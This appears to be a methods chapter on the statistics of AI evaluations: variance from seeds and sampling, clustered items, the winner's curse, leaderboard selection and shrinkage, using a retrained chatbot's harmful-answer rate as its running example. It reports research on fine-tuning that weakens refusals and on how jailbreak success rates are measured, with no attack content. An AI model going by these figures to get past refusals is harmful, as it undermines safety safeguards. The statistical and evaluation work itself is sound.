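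(variance between the items' averages + average variance of answers to the same item) ÷ n

The error bar shows how much one trained model's score would vary on other items of the same kind. It leaves out variation between training runs, so it is too narrow for a claim about the method that produced the model.

Testers can reduce the variance that comes from inconsistent answers to the same item by asking each item several times. In Miller's example, where the items' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each item twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

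Some testers instead set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model at that setting, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between items. A model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time may get it right every time at temperature zero, and a question it gets right 40% of the time may be wrong every time. In his example, this triples the variance.

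Readers can interpret an interval properly only if they know which sources of variation it covers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, states that its intervals cover the choice of test scenarios but not the wording of the prompt.

### Splitting the spread between the five chatbots

The developer's five rates are 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.5%, 2.0% and 2.5%. Their variance is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by one less than the number of runs:

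(1.0² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1.0²) ÷ 4 = 0.625 squared percentage points

Some of this spread would appear even if all five versions had the same true rate, because each count is based on only 400 answers. If we treat the answers as independent draws, the variance from sampling is p(1 − p)/n = 0.015 × 0.985 / 400, or about 0.37 squared points. Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves about 0.26 squared points for training, so the true rates of the five versions have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

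The split assumes independent draws. If all five versions answered the same 400 requests, an unusually hard set would raise all five counts and add nothing to the spread between them. Sampling would then explain less than 0.37, and training more than 0.26. At temperature zero, with the same requests each time, training would explain the whole spread.

Five runs are also too few to estimate a variance well. If all five versions had a true rate of 1.5%, a spread this wide or wider would occur about 15% of the time, so the developer can't be sure that the seed matters.

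Averaging over seeds makes the new rate more precise but not the baseline, which is still based on 12 harmful answers. The baseline now contributes about 85% of the variance in the difference between the two rates. After accounting for the small number of seeds, the 95% interval for the 50% reduction runs from a 77% reduction to a 7% increase. The developer can narrow this interval without more training by collecting more answers from the old chatbot. With 2,000 answers at the same harmful rate, the interval would run from a 74% reduction to a 5% reduction.

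### A safety test repeated with five seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council measured this kind of variation on a safety test. Many companies fine-tune a general model by training it further on their own examples. Earlier studies had found that this can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. The researchers wanted to know how repeatable such findings are.

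They fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on two sets of 14,624 harmless instructions with answers, called Dolly and Alpaca. They used five different seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 models. They made another 50 by fine-tuning Llama on answers it had written itself. This damaged its refusals much less, which suggests that the new content contributes more to the damage than fine-tuning itself.

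The researchers then gave all 150 models 440 unsafe requests, ten from each of 44 categories. Another language model judged whether each answer gave real help with the request. A model's harmfulness score is the share of requests it helped with.

The largest difference between seeds was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. These scores correspond to refusing 27% and 18% of unsafe requests. A researcher who compared these two models could report that a safety method had raised the refusal rate by half, even though the difference was due only to chance.

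Besides training, chance in the models' answers contributed to the gap between seeds, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. If five models had the same true score and gave independent answers to 440 requests, their highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 5 points. The 9-point gap was also the widest among 20 groups of five models, and the widest of 20 gaps is usually large.

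The main finding was much more stable than the individual scores. Fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness for both open models and both original datasets, whichever seed the researchers used. Smaller effects were less consistent. Llama's average score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have concluded the opposite. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards to the process.

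Fraser and colleagues accept that repeated runs are expensive. They ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

### Reasoning scores on 30 problems

On a short test, random variation in a model's answers can alone hide a large gain or create the appearance of one. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined mathematics tests including AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, and AMC'23, which has 40. One more correct answer raises the AIME score by 3.3 points. The researchers ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers. They did not retrain any model, so their results do not include variation from training.

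The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The larger figures are probably ranges, because independent answers to 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. In the paper's later results, most standard deviations on AIME'24 are between 2 and 8 points. Changing the temperature shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on a different computing cluster shifted its AIME score by up to 8.

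The researchers then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten runs on each of the smallest tests. Many teams had used reinforcement learning to improve R1-Distill-1.5B, and the developers of three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% over it on several tests. In the retest, R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, while the Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the gains was statistically significant.

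Other gains remained on retesting. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, averaged 37.0%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found significant improvements across their tests. FastCuRL reached 36.3%, but its advantage shrank on the following year's AIME problems, which suggests that its training had suited the older test too closely. Supervised fine-tuning gave more dependable gains. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on the newer problems, while the model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

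Averaging the recommended ten runs removes only some of the uncertainty. For a score of 28.7% on 30 problems, the usual formula gives a variance of 68 squared points. The ten runs of R1-Distill had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, or a variance of 23, so roughly a third of the total comes from randomness in the model's answers and the rest from the choice of problems. Averaging ten runs cuts the first part from 23 to 2.3 but leaves the second unchanged, so the standard error for a claim about competition problems in general falls only from 8.3 to 6.9 points.

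Results vary less between runs when a test has more questions. *Jais 3* (2026) reports results for a family of Arabic-centred models, each run three times on every test. Almost 90% of the results moved by less than 1 point. The least stable test had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

### Training variation compared with sampling error

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports how much accuracy varied between training runs of a model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The researchers had spent several weeks comparing training datasets by accuracy. Then they retrained one version with three seeds and changed nothing else. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same questions, without random sampling of answers. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every difference between datasets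 or training methods that they had been trying to explain, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

They describe the training variation as roughly twice the usual sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions, but do not say which figures they compare. The range of 7.7 points is 2.3 times that error, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points is 1.3 times. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the ratio is very uncertain. Two of the three scores are nearly identical, and the third model often failed to give its answer in the requested form, so the variation may be better described as an occasional bad run than as an even scatter.

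A similar ratio appears in *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which covers a model for finding related sentences in ancient texts. The standard deviation over three training seeds was about half the width of the 95% interval for the choice of test sentences. Half the width is about two standard errors, so here too the results varied about twice as much with training as with sampling. But in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), training raised a mathematics model's score on 83 problems from 66.0% to 76.5%, and the spread over three training runs was only 0.3 points. The ratio evidently depends on the model, the training method and the test, so a ratio from one study can't be applied to another.

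A large effect can be clear even with few training seeds. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a model to work on a spoken request while the user is still talking. On 200 tasks with checkable answers, the original model completed 48%, and models from three training seeds averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval for that average is wide, about 61% to 85%, but it lies well above 48%. Results varied more between seeds on multiple-choice questions, so the overall result is more reliable than the results for each type of task. An independent repeat would be especially useful because the paper is a preprint, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the text under Li and Shi's direction.

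The version of the model that Li and Shi released completed 80% of the tasks. The relative gain is 67% for that version but 52% for the average over seeds.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found effects far larger than their seed variation. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning texts was mainly in Greek. Afterwards, nearly all were, with every seed. One difference in accuracy also remained credible, a gap of 6.9 points between two training methods. It is no larger than the gap between seeds, but it comes from 15 separately trained models, so one lucky or unlucky run could not have produced it.

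### Comparing two models on the same items

Researchers can often get a more precise comparison at no extra cost by testing both models on the same items and analysing the difference item by item. If both models find the same items hard, an unlucky choice of items lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

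where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and the correlation measures how far the models agree on which items are hard. If the standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of items. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at one third, but his formula gives one half.)

In the chatbot example, suppose the old chatbot and the first retrained version answered the same 400 requests. If both harmful answers after retraining came from requests that the old chatbot had also failed, then 10 answers improved and none got worse. Comparing the two versions request by request then reduces the standard error of the 2.5-point difference from 0.92 to 0.78 points and narrows the 95% interval from 0.7–4.3 points to 1.0–4.0. But if the two versions failed on entirely different requests, 12 answers improved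 and 2 got worse, and pairing the answers does not help. Both cases give the same totals of 12 and 2, so the developer needs to publish the results for each request for readers to tell which occurred.

Pairing makes the comparison between two finished models more precise, but it does not show whether another training run would have produced a model as good.

### Items that come in groups

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that each item provides new information. But many tests contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or one problem repeated with different numbers. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage can provide little more information than one. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding, for every pair of items in the same group, the product of their deviations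 from the average score. The error bar gets wider if the model tends to get items in the same group right or wrong together.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was 3 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

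We can also estimate the effect in advance. If every group contains m items and the correlation within groups is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked this formula against repeated draws of 100 school mathematics problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

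The correlation within templates was 0.74. The simple formula predicted a 2.8-fold increase, but the increase was 3.5-fold on the problems set aside for checking. The prediction was too low because the formula doesn't account for the small pool of templates. Drawing many templates from a small pool without repeats makes the 100-template score unusually steady. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction matched the measured increase.

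If the developer wrote the 400 risky requests as 40 scenarios with 10 rewordings each, even a correlation of 0.05 between results within a scenario would widen the interval around the original 83% reduction enough to include no effect. This correlation is far below the 0.74 for mathematics templates and close to the 0.037 that Qiu found for programming tasks from the same software project. Pairing could recover some of the lost precision.

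Clustered errors are unreliable when a test has only a few groups. With 10 templates, Qiu's intervals based on resampling whole templates covered the true score 85% of the time. With two software projects, the equivalent intervals covered it 53% of the time, and with one project they never did, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project. Estimating the correlation from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98%, but only for tests that count one attempt per problem. For scores that allow 16 attempts, coverage fell as low as 76%.

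### Error bars for few items or few failures

Miller's advice to use ordinary standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this approach for tests with thousands of items but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated thousands of test results from models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals also contained it less often than they should when there was little data.

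Rare failures cause the same problem in larger tests. For the first retrained chatbot, which gave 2 harmful answers in 400, the usual formula gives an interval from −0.2% to 1.2%, although a negative rate is impossible. If the chatbot's true rate is 0.5%, the interval includes that rate only about 86% of the time. Most misses happen when no harmful answers appear, because the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero.

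Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for a single score. The Wilson interval contains the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising, and for 2 in 400 it runs from 0.14% to 1.8%. The simplest Bayesian interval comes from treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updating on the data. It gives nearly the same result, and both take a few lines of code in standard software. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for clustered items and other complicated designs because they are easier to extend.

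### How many runs a claim needs

Collecting more answers from one trained model is cheap, and it is tempting to treat them as repeats of the whole study. Suppose that the developer trains m models and collects k batches of 400 answers from each. If the answers are independent, the variance of the average rate is

training variance ÷ m + sampling variance ÷ (m × k)

Ten batches from one model give a variance of 0.26 + 0.37/10, or 0.29 squared points, and a standard error of 0.54 points. One batch from each of ten models gives a variance of 0.26/10 + 0.37/10, or 0.06 squared points, and a standard error of 0.25 points. Both plans collect 4,000 answers, but the second is more than twice as precise. Even with unlimited answers from a single model, the standard error cannot fall below 0.5 points, because all the answers are affected by the same random variation in training.

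*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) calculates one interval for three trained scoring models as they are, and another that also allows for the choice of training seeds. The second interval is wider, but the effect is positive in both.

To plan a comparison between two training methods, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of seeds each method needs:

seeds = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

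The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, they needed about 11 seeds to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources to run either number of seeds.

In the chatbot example, the standard deviation between runs is √0.625, or 0.79 points. If the developer compares retraining with another training method that has a rate of 3.0% and a similar spread, the formula gives these numbers:

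| Claimed reduction from 3.0% | Difference in points | Seeds for each method |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 24 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 146 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed. The smallest seed counts are somewhat too low, because the formula is for a known standard deviation and the developer estimated it from five runs. Over the 95% interval for that estimate, detecting a 50% reduction could take from 3 to 49 seeds.

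A similar calculation gives the number of test questions needed to compare two finished models. Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 independent questions. Correcting the saving from pairing to one half reduces this to about 727.

Collecting more answers per model can reduce the number of seeds needed, but only while sampling contributes much of the spread. With 1,600 answers from each model instead of 400, the developer would need 4 seeds for each method to detect a 50% reduction, down from 6. Even with unlimited answers, the formula would still give 3 seeds for each method.

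## Why selected results overstate the effect

A developer who announces only the best of the five retrained chatbots will claim an 83% reduction, although the average is 50%. Every count behind the claim is correct, but the 83% figure is too high because the developer chose which result to report after seeing them all.

A measured result is the true effect plus luck. Good and bad luck roughly cancel across all results, but not across results picked for being large, because a result can be large through a large effect, good luck or both. On average, the picked results have had more good luck than the rest, and a repeat will not reproduce that luck. Statisticians call this overstatement of the effect the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

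### The best of several equal versions

Suppose a developer tests k versions that are all equally good. If the chance that one result falls below some value x is F(x), the chance that all k independent results fall below it is F(x)^k. This gives the distribution of the best result and therefore its average. When the noise follows a normal curve, the best result is on average

true value + c × standard error

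where c depends only on k. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, put c at 1.163 for 5 versions and 1.539 for 10. The same calculation gives 1.867 for 20.

In the chatbot example, a lower count is better, so choosing the best count favours counts that luck has lowered. In the table, every version is assumed to have a true rate of 1.5%, which is a real reduction of 50%, and the baseline stays at 12 harmful answers. The counts come from the exact distribution rather than the normal curve, which fits small counts poorly.

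| Versions tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Harmful answers from the best, in 400 | Reduction reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 72% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 78% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 83% |

A developer with 20 equally good versions could therefore expect to announce an 83% reduction when the true reduction for each is 50%. Larger tests reduce the overstatement, because it is proportional to the standard error. With 4,000 answers from each version, the best of 20 would show a reduction of about 62%.

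Luck inflates the best result less when the versions are similar or answer the same requests, because they then share much of their luck. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 removes 29% of it, and a correlation of 1, as with identical versions, removes all of it.

### What people choose among

Picking the best of several seeds selects for luck in training as well as luck on the test. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers that reported results on a popular reading test. None used a significance test or a confidence interval, and most gave only the best model's score and left out how many models the team had trained. Without that number, readers can't estimate how much luck to subtract.

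Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may release the one that scores best. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so their scores are usually highly correlated, and picking the best of ten checkpoints inflates the result less than picking the best of ten seeds.

When variants use different prompts or settings, the winner may really be better, but its score is still too high if the same questions were used both to choose it and to measure it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, used two search programs to look for good prompts for 11 open models, then compared ways of reporting the result on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search program. Luck doesn't explain all of this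 gap, because the reference value describes a rule that spreads its choice over several prompts, while the winning score is for a single prompt. But the gap is large enough to reverse a decision. For the model Yi-1.5, the default prompt scored 19.6% on mathematics and the winner of one search scored 21.4%, although the reference value for the tuned system was only 19.3%.

Companies can choose which results to publish out of public view. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

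Those 27 variants were probably similar, so treating them as 27 independent tries would exaggerate the problem. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that, over a range of plausible correlations, 27 correlated variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range. In one family of fine-tuned models evaluated on two tests, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. The smaller test accounted for 91% of the random variation in that average, and the models' results were much less correlated on it. The leaderboard they studied ranks models by their average score on six tests, so the correlation between average scores is the one that matters there.

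A team that runs several benchmarks can choose which result to put in the headline. If retraining has no effect and the team runs ten independent safety tests, the chance that at least one shows a significant improvement is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%.

Selection also happens between papers, when researchers or editors leave null results unpublished. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, plotted more than a million results from the medical literature, each divided by its standard error. Strikingly few lie between −2 and 2, where results are not significant. Heyard and Held (2025), in *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, recount that 97% of the 100 original studies in one psychology replication project reported a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found a significant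 result in the same direction.

### Records on public leaderboards

Picking a leaderboard's winner by its score tends to inflate that score, even if every company submits one model and reports it honestly. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated this inflation for 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They repeatedly drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models, and measured how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full test. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it to the noise of the full test.

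The top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest corrections, 3.07 and 3.86, were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The researchers also compared 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two systems tied for first with 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The record on that test rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9-point inflation. Those seven records may still reflect real progress, but their margins alone are weak evidence of it.

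To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score differed between the halves by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. The method corrects only for the choice of tasks, not for private variants or for randomness in the answers. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

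Many leaderboard gaps are too small to support a claim that one model is better, even without selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard and found only three where the gap passed an ordinary significance test. One of those three gaps would no longer be significant if the developer of the higher-ranked model had privately tried as few as three variants.

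### The significance filter

A study can overstate an effect even if the researchers run it once and report everything, because readers and journals pay more attention to significant results. This selection is called the significance filter.

Suppose that retraining really cuts harmful answers by 40%. A test of 400 answers from each version will on average find 12 harmful answers before retraining and 7.2 after it. The true logarithm of the risk ratio is ln(0.6) = −0.51, and with the expected counts the standard error is

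√(1/7.2 − 1/400 + 1/12 − 1/400) = 0.47

A significant result must be at least 1.96 × 0.47 = 0.91 below zero on the logarithmic scale, a reduction of about 60%. A study that measured the true 40% exactly would therefore not be significant. To reach significance, a study must overestimate the reduction by at least 0.86 standard errors, which happens by chance about one time in five. Significant estimates average −1.17 on the logarithmic scale, a reduction of about 69%.

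This calculation uses the same standard error for every study. With real counts, the threshold for significance depends on the baseline each study finds. If the baseline is 12 harmful answers, a fall to 4 (67%) isn't significant but a fall to 3 (75%) is. When the threshold varies in this way, about one study in six is significant, and the average reduction among those studies is about 73%.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. Here, on the logarithmic scale, it is 1.17/0.51, or 2.3. In terms of percentage reductions, 69% is 1.7 times 40%. The ratio depends on a study's power, which is its chance of giving a significant result if the effect has the assumed size. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, but below 50% it rises quickly. The chatbot test has a power of about 20%.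 To reach 80%, the developer would need about 2,600 answers from each version, and significant results would then average about a 44% reduction.

Selecting significant results can also make confidence intervals less reliable. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is below 50%, the intervals from significant studies contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level. In this example, a 95% interval from a significant study contains the true value of 40% only about 87% of the time.

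Noise, as well as a real effect, can carry a result past the significance threshold, and a small study has more noise. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) explains why it is therefore a fallacy to find a small study's significant result especially impressive because the study had so little chance of finding one.

Gelman and Carlin show how large the overstatement can be, using a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a sample of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. This 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, significant estimates from a study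 of this size would be 8 times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

The assumed true effect has to come from outside the study. If the developer took the observed 83% as the true effect, the power would be 65% and the exaggeration ratio 1.2. Those figures look reassuring only because the calculation assumes that the estimate in doubt is correct.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that the exaggeration ratio helps neither to design studies nor to interpret them, and that researchers would learn more from the smallest observed effect that could be significant. In the chatbot test this is the 60% threshold, and calculating it requires no guess about the true effect. Gelman replied that the ratio shows what goes wrong when people select on significance. He recommends it to others, though he rarely needs it himself because he doesn't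 summarize results that way. Lakens's threshold shows that a true effect of 40% can't come out significant unless it is overestimated, and the ratio gives the average size of the overestimate.

### Shrinking the 83%

Readers can correct for luck by combining the result with what they expected before the study. They state this expectation as a prior, a distribution of plausible true effects. If the prior is a normal curve centred on no effect, with standard deviation τ, the best estimate afterwards is

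observed log ratio × τ² ÷ (τ² + standard error²)

The multiplier is always below 1, so the estimate moves towards no effect. This movement, called shrinkage, is larger when the study is noisier.

The observed log ratio in the chatbot example is −1.79, with a standard error of 0.76. Suppose a sceptic thinks that most retraining methods change little and sets τ to 0.5, which puts about two thirds of true effects between a 39% reduction and a 65% increase. The multiplier is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.58) = 0.30, which turns −1.79 into −0.54, a reduction of 42%. Someone who thinks that large effects are common might set τ to 1.5, which gives a multiplier of 0.80 and an estimated reduction of 76%.

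| Data | Observed reduction | Estimate with τ = 0.5 | Estimate with τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 2 harmful answers in 400 | 83% | 42% | 76% |
| 120 and 20 harmful answers in 4,000 | 83% | 77% | 83% |

With 400 answers, the estimate depends mostly on the reader's prior. The sceptic's 95% interval runs from a 74% reduction to a 32% increase, so the sceptic isn't sure that retraining helps. With 4,000 answers, the two readers nearly agree.

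### Where a prior can come from

A prior can be estimated from past studies. Under van Zwet and Cator's model, the variance of past estimates is the variance of the real effects plus the variance from noise, so subtracting the noise variance leaves τ², the variance of the real effects. Suppose the developer's company has run 30 earlier comparisons, and their log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.9 and a typical standard error of 0.75. Then τ² is 0.81 − 0.56 = 0.25, so τ = 0.5, as in the sceptic's prior.

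Medicine has the records to do this on a large scale. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates a prior from more than 20,000 randomized trials in Cochrane's database. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018) checks a default prior for treatment effects against 37,773 sets of trial results with yes-or-no outcomes. Whether an answer is harmful or harmless is also a yes-or-no outcome.

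The method shrinks a new result too little if the earlier results were themselves selected. When researchers publish mainly large effects, the collected estimates are too spread out, which makes τ too large. Medical researchers often test many possible predictors one at a time and keep only the significant ones for their main analysis. The first round of tests should be largely free of selection, so van Zwet and Cator collected 732 results of this kind from 51 articles.

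The earlier studies must also resemble the new one. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* concedes that statisticians may not accept a new trial as just another draw from tens of thousands of others. The same doubt applies to a new safety method. A company's last 30 comparisons may have tested small changes to a prompt, and those results would be little help in judging a new way of training.

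### Do sceptical priors punish breakthroughs?

Selected results overstate the effect when the study is small. If retraining really cuts harmful answers by 83%, a reader with τ = 0.5 will on average estimate a cut of about 42% from tests of 400 answers. The raw estimate doesn't have this bias on the logarithmic scale if the developer reports every test.

Readers don't know the true effect, and most striking results in a field may come from ordinary methods and good luck. Van Zwet and Cator show that if the prior is correct, then for any given observed result the raw estimate is too large on average, while the estimate shrunk using that prior is right on average. Over a whole field, raw estimates overstate the size of effects by more than shrunken ones understate it. This argument depends on the prior. If a field produces many failures and a few enormous successes, a normal prior fits it badly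 and will shrink the successes too much.

An estimate from a precise study shrinks little. If a developer with a real breakthrough collects 4,000 answers from each version, the sceptic's estimate rises from 42% to 77%. Allowing for variation between training runs, roughly estimated from the five seeds, lowers the 77% to about 65%, and the developer would need to train more versions to raise it again.

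### Preregistration, fresh tests and full reporting

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data. The developer could commit to five seeds, one set of requests, a named baseline and the average as the main result. The headline would then be 50%, and the developer couldn't switch to the best seed or a more favourable benchmark without readers noticing. In the biology trial described earlier, the researchers led with the registered main outcome, which showed no benefit, even though the result in cell culture was better.

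A registered plan doesn't make a small study more precise. If a hundred teams preregister the 400-answer test and readers remember only the significant results, they will still remember a reduction of about 70% when the true reduction is 40%. A public register, however, lets others see which studies never reported a result.

Once a developer has chosen a version, a fresh test set corrects its score. Real differences between the five versions account for about 41% of the variance in their rates (0.26 of 0.625 squared points), so the chatbot that gave 2 harmful answers should keep about 41% of its lead over the average in a new test. Its rate was 1 point below the average of 1.5%, so on new requests we would expect about 1.1%, or 4.4 harmful answers in 400, which is a reduction of about 64%. This prediction is rough because there are only five seeds, but the developer can measure the rate by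 collecting 400 new answers.

The 64% is a fair figure for users who will get that particular chatbot, but someone who repeats the method once should expect the 50% average. Bajgar and colleagues accept that companies often train several models and use the best. They suggest reporting the expected best result from a fixed number of runs, so that a team can't improve its score just by doing more runs.

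Xu and colleagues point out that the winner's curse also affects private benchmarks, because it comes from noise in the scores and can occur even when nobody has seen the questions. So the new requests must play no part in choosing the winner, even if they are kept secret. If the developer dislikes the new result and goes back to try another version, those requests have become part of the selection.

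Reporting every variant lets readers correct for selection themselves. With all five counts, they can calculate the average and the spread. If they know only the number of variants, they can still estimate how much luck raised the best result. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every submitted variant, with no option to withdraw it. They also propose a published limit on private testing, such as three variants per company at a time.

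If a company doesn't disclose how many versions it tried, readers can use Yang and Chen's approach to calculate how many tries it could have made before the evidence stopped being convincing. If retraining had no effect, one comparison would show a reduction as convincing as the developer's 83% about 0.9% of the time. The chance that at least one comparison would do so is 4.5% with five independent tries and 5.4% with six. The evidence that retraining has any effect therefore meets the usual 5% limit with five undisclosed tries but not with six, unless the versions were similar.

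## What counts as a success: attempts, test items and judges

So far we have assumed that the developer's two counts of harmful answers, 12 and 2, measure the same thing, with the chatbot answering each request once in both tests and every request asking for something harmful. We have also assumed that the judge, the person or program that decides which answers are harmful, makes no mistakes. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the developer can report a large reduction that has little to do with the chatbot's safety.

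Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, study this problem in red teaming, where testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which they obtained a response judged harmful. The researchers argue that for two such rates to be comparable, they must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

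More data can't fix a failure of the first condition. In the researchers' example, a trial compares three-year survival under standard care with two-year survival under a new drug. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't show that the drug is better.

### One response against 392

Their central case comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared a new method of getting past a model's refusals with an established one. On the same Llama 2 model, the new method scored 0.89 and the established one 0.31, which looks like a nearly threefold advantage.

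Huang and colleagues generated and judged one response to each request for the established method. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request, 8 under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the one to be judged. Chouldechova and colleagues found that picking a response this way gives only a slightly lower rate than counting a success whenever any response passes the judge. The 0.89 for the new method is therefore close to the share of requests with at least one success in 392 tries, while the 0.31 for the established method is the share with a success in a single try.

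If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but the two figures don't show that it is. A fairer test would also give the established method 392 responses per request.

Readers often can't tell which quantity a paper reports. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests that succeed on any attempt, and others use it for the success rate of the single best variant applied to every request. The second figure tends to be too high if the researchers chose the variant on the same requests (the winner's curse). Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously, and that the code for calculating it is often missing from the published code.

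### From one attempt to a thousand

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if every attempt is independent and has the same chance of failure. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p, the chance that k answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^k, as in the calculation behind the rule of three. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the running example, p is 3.0% for the old chatbot and 0.5% for the retrained one.

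| Attempts per request | Old chatbot | Retrained chatbot | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 4.9% | 81% |
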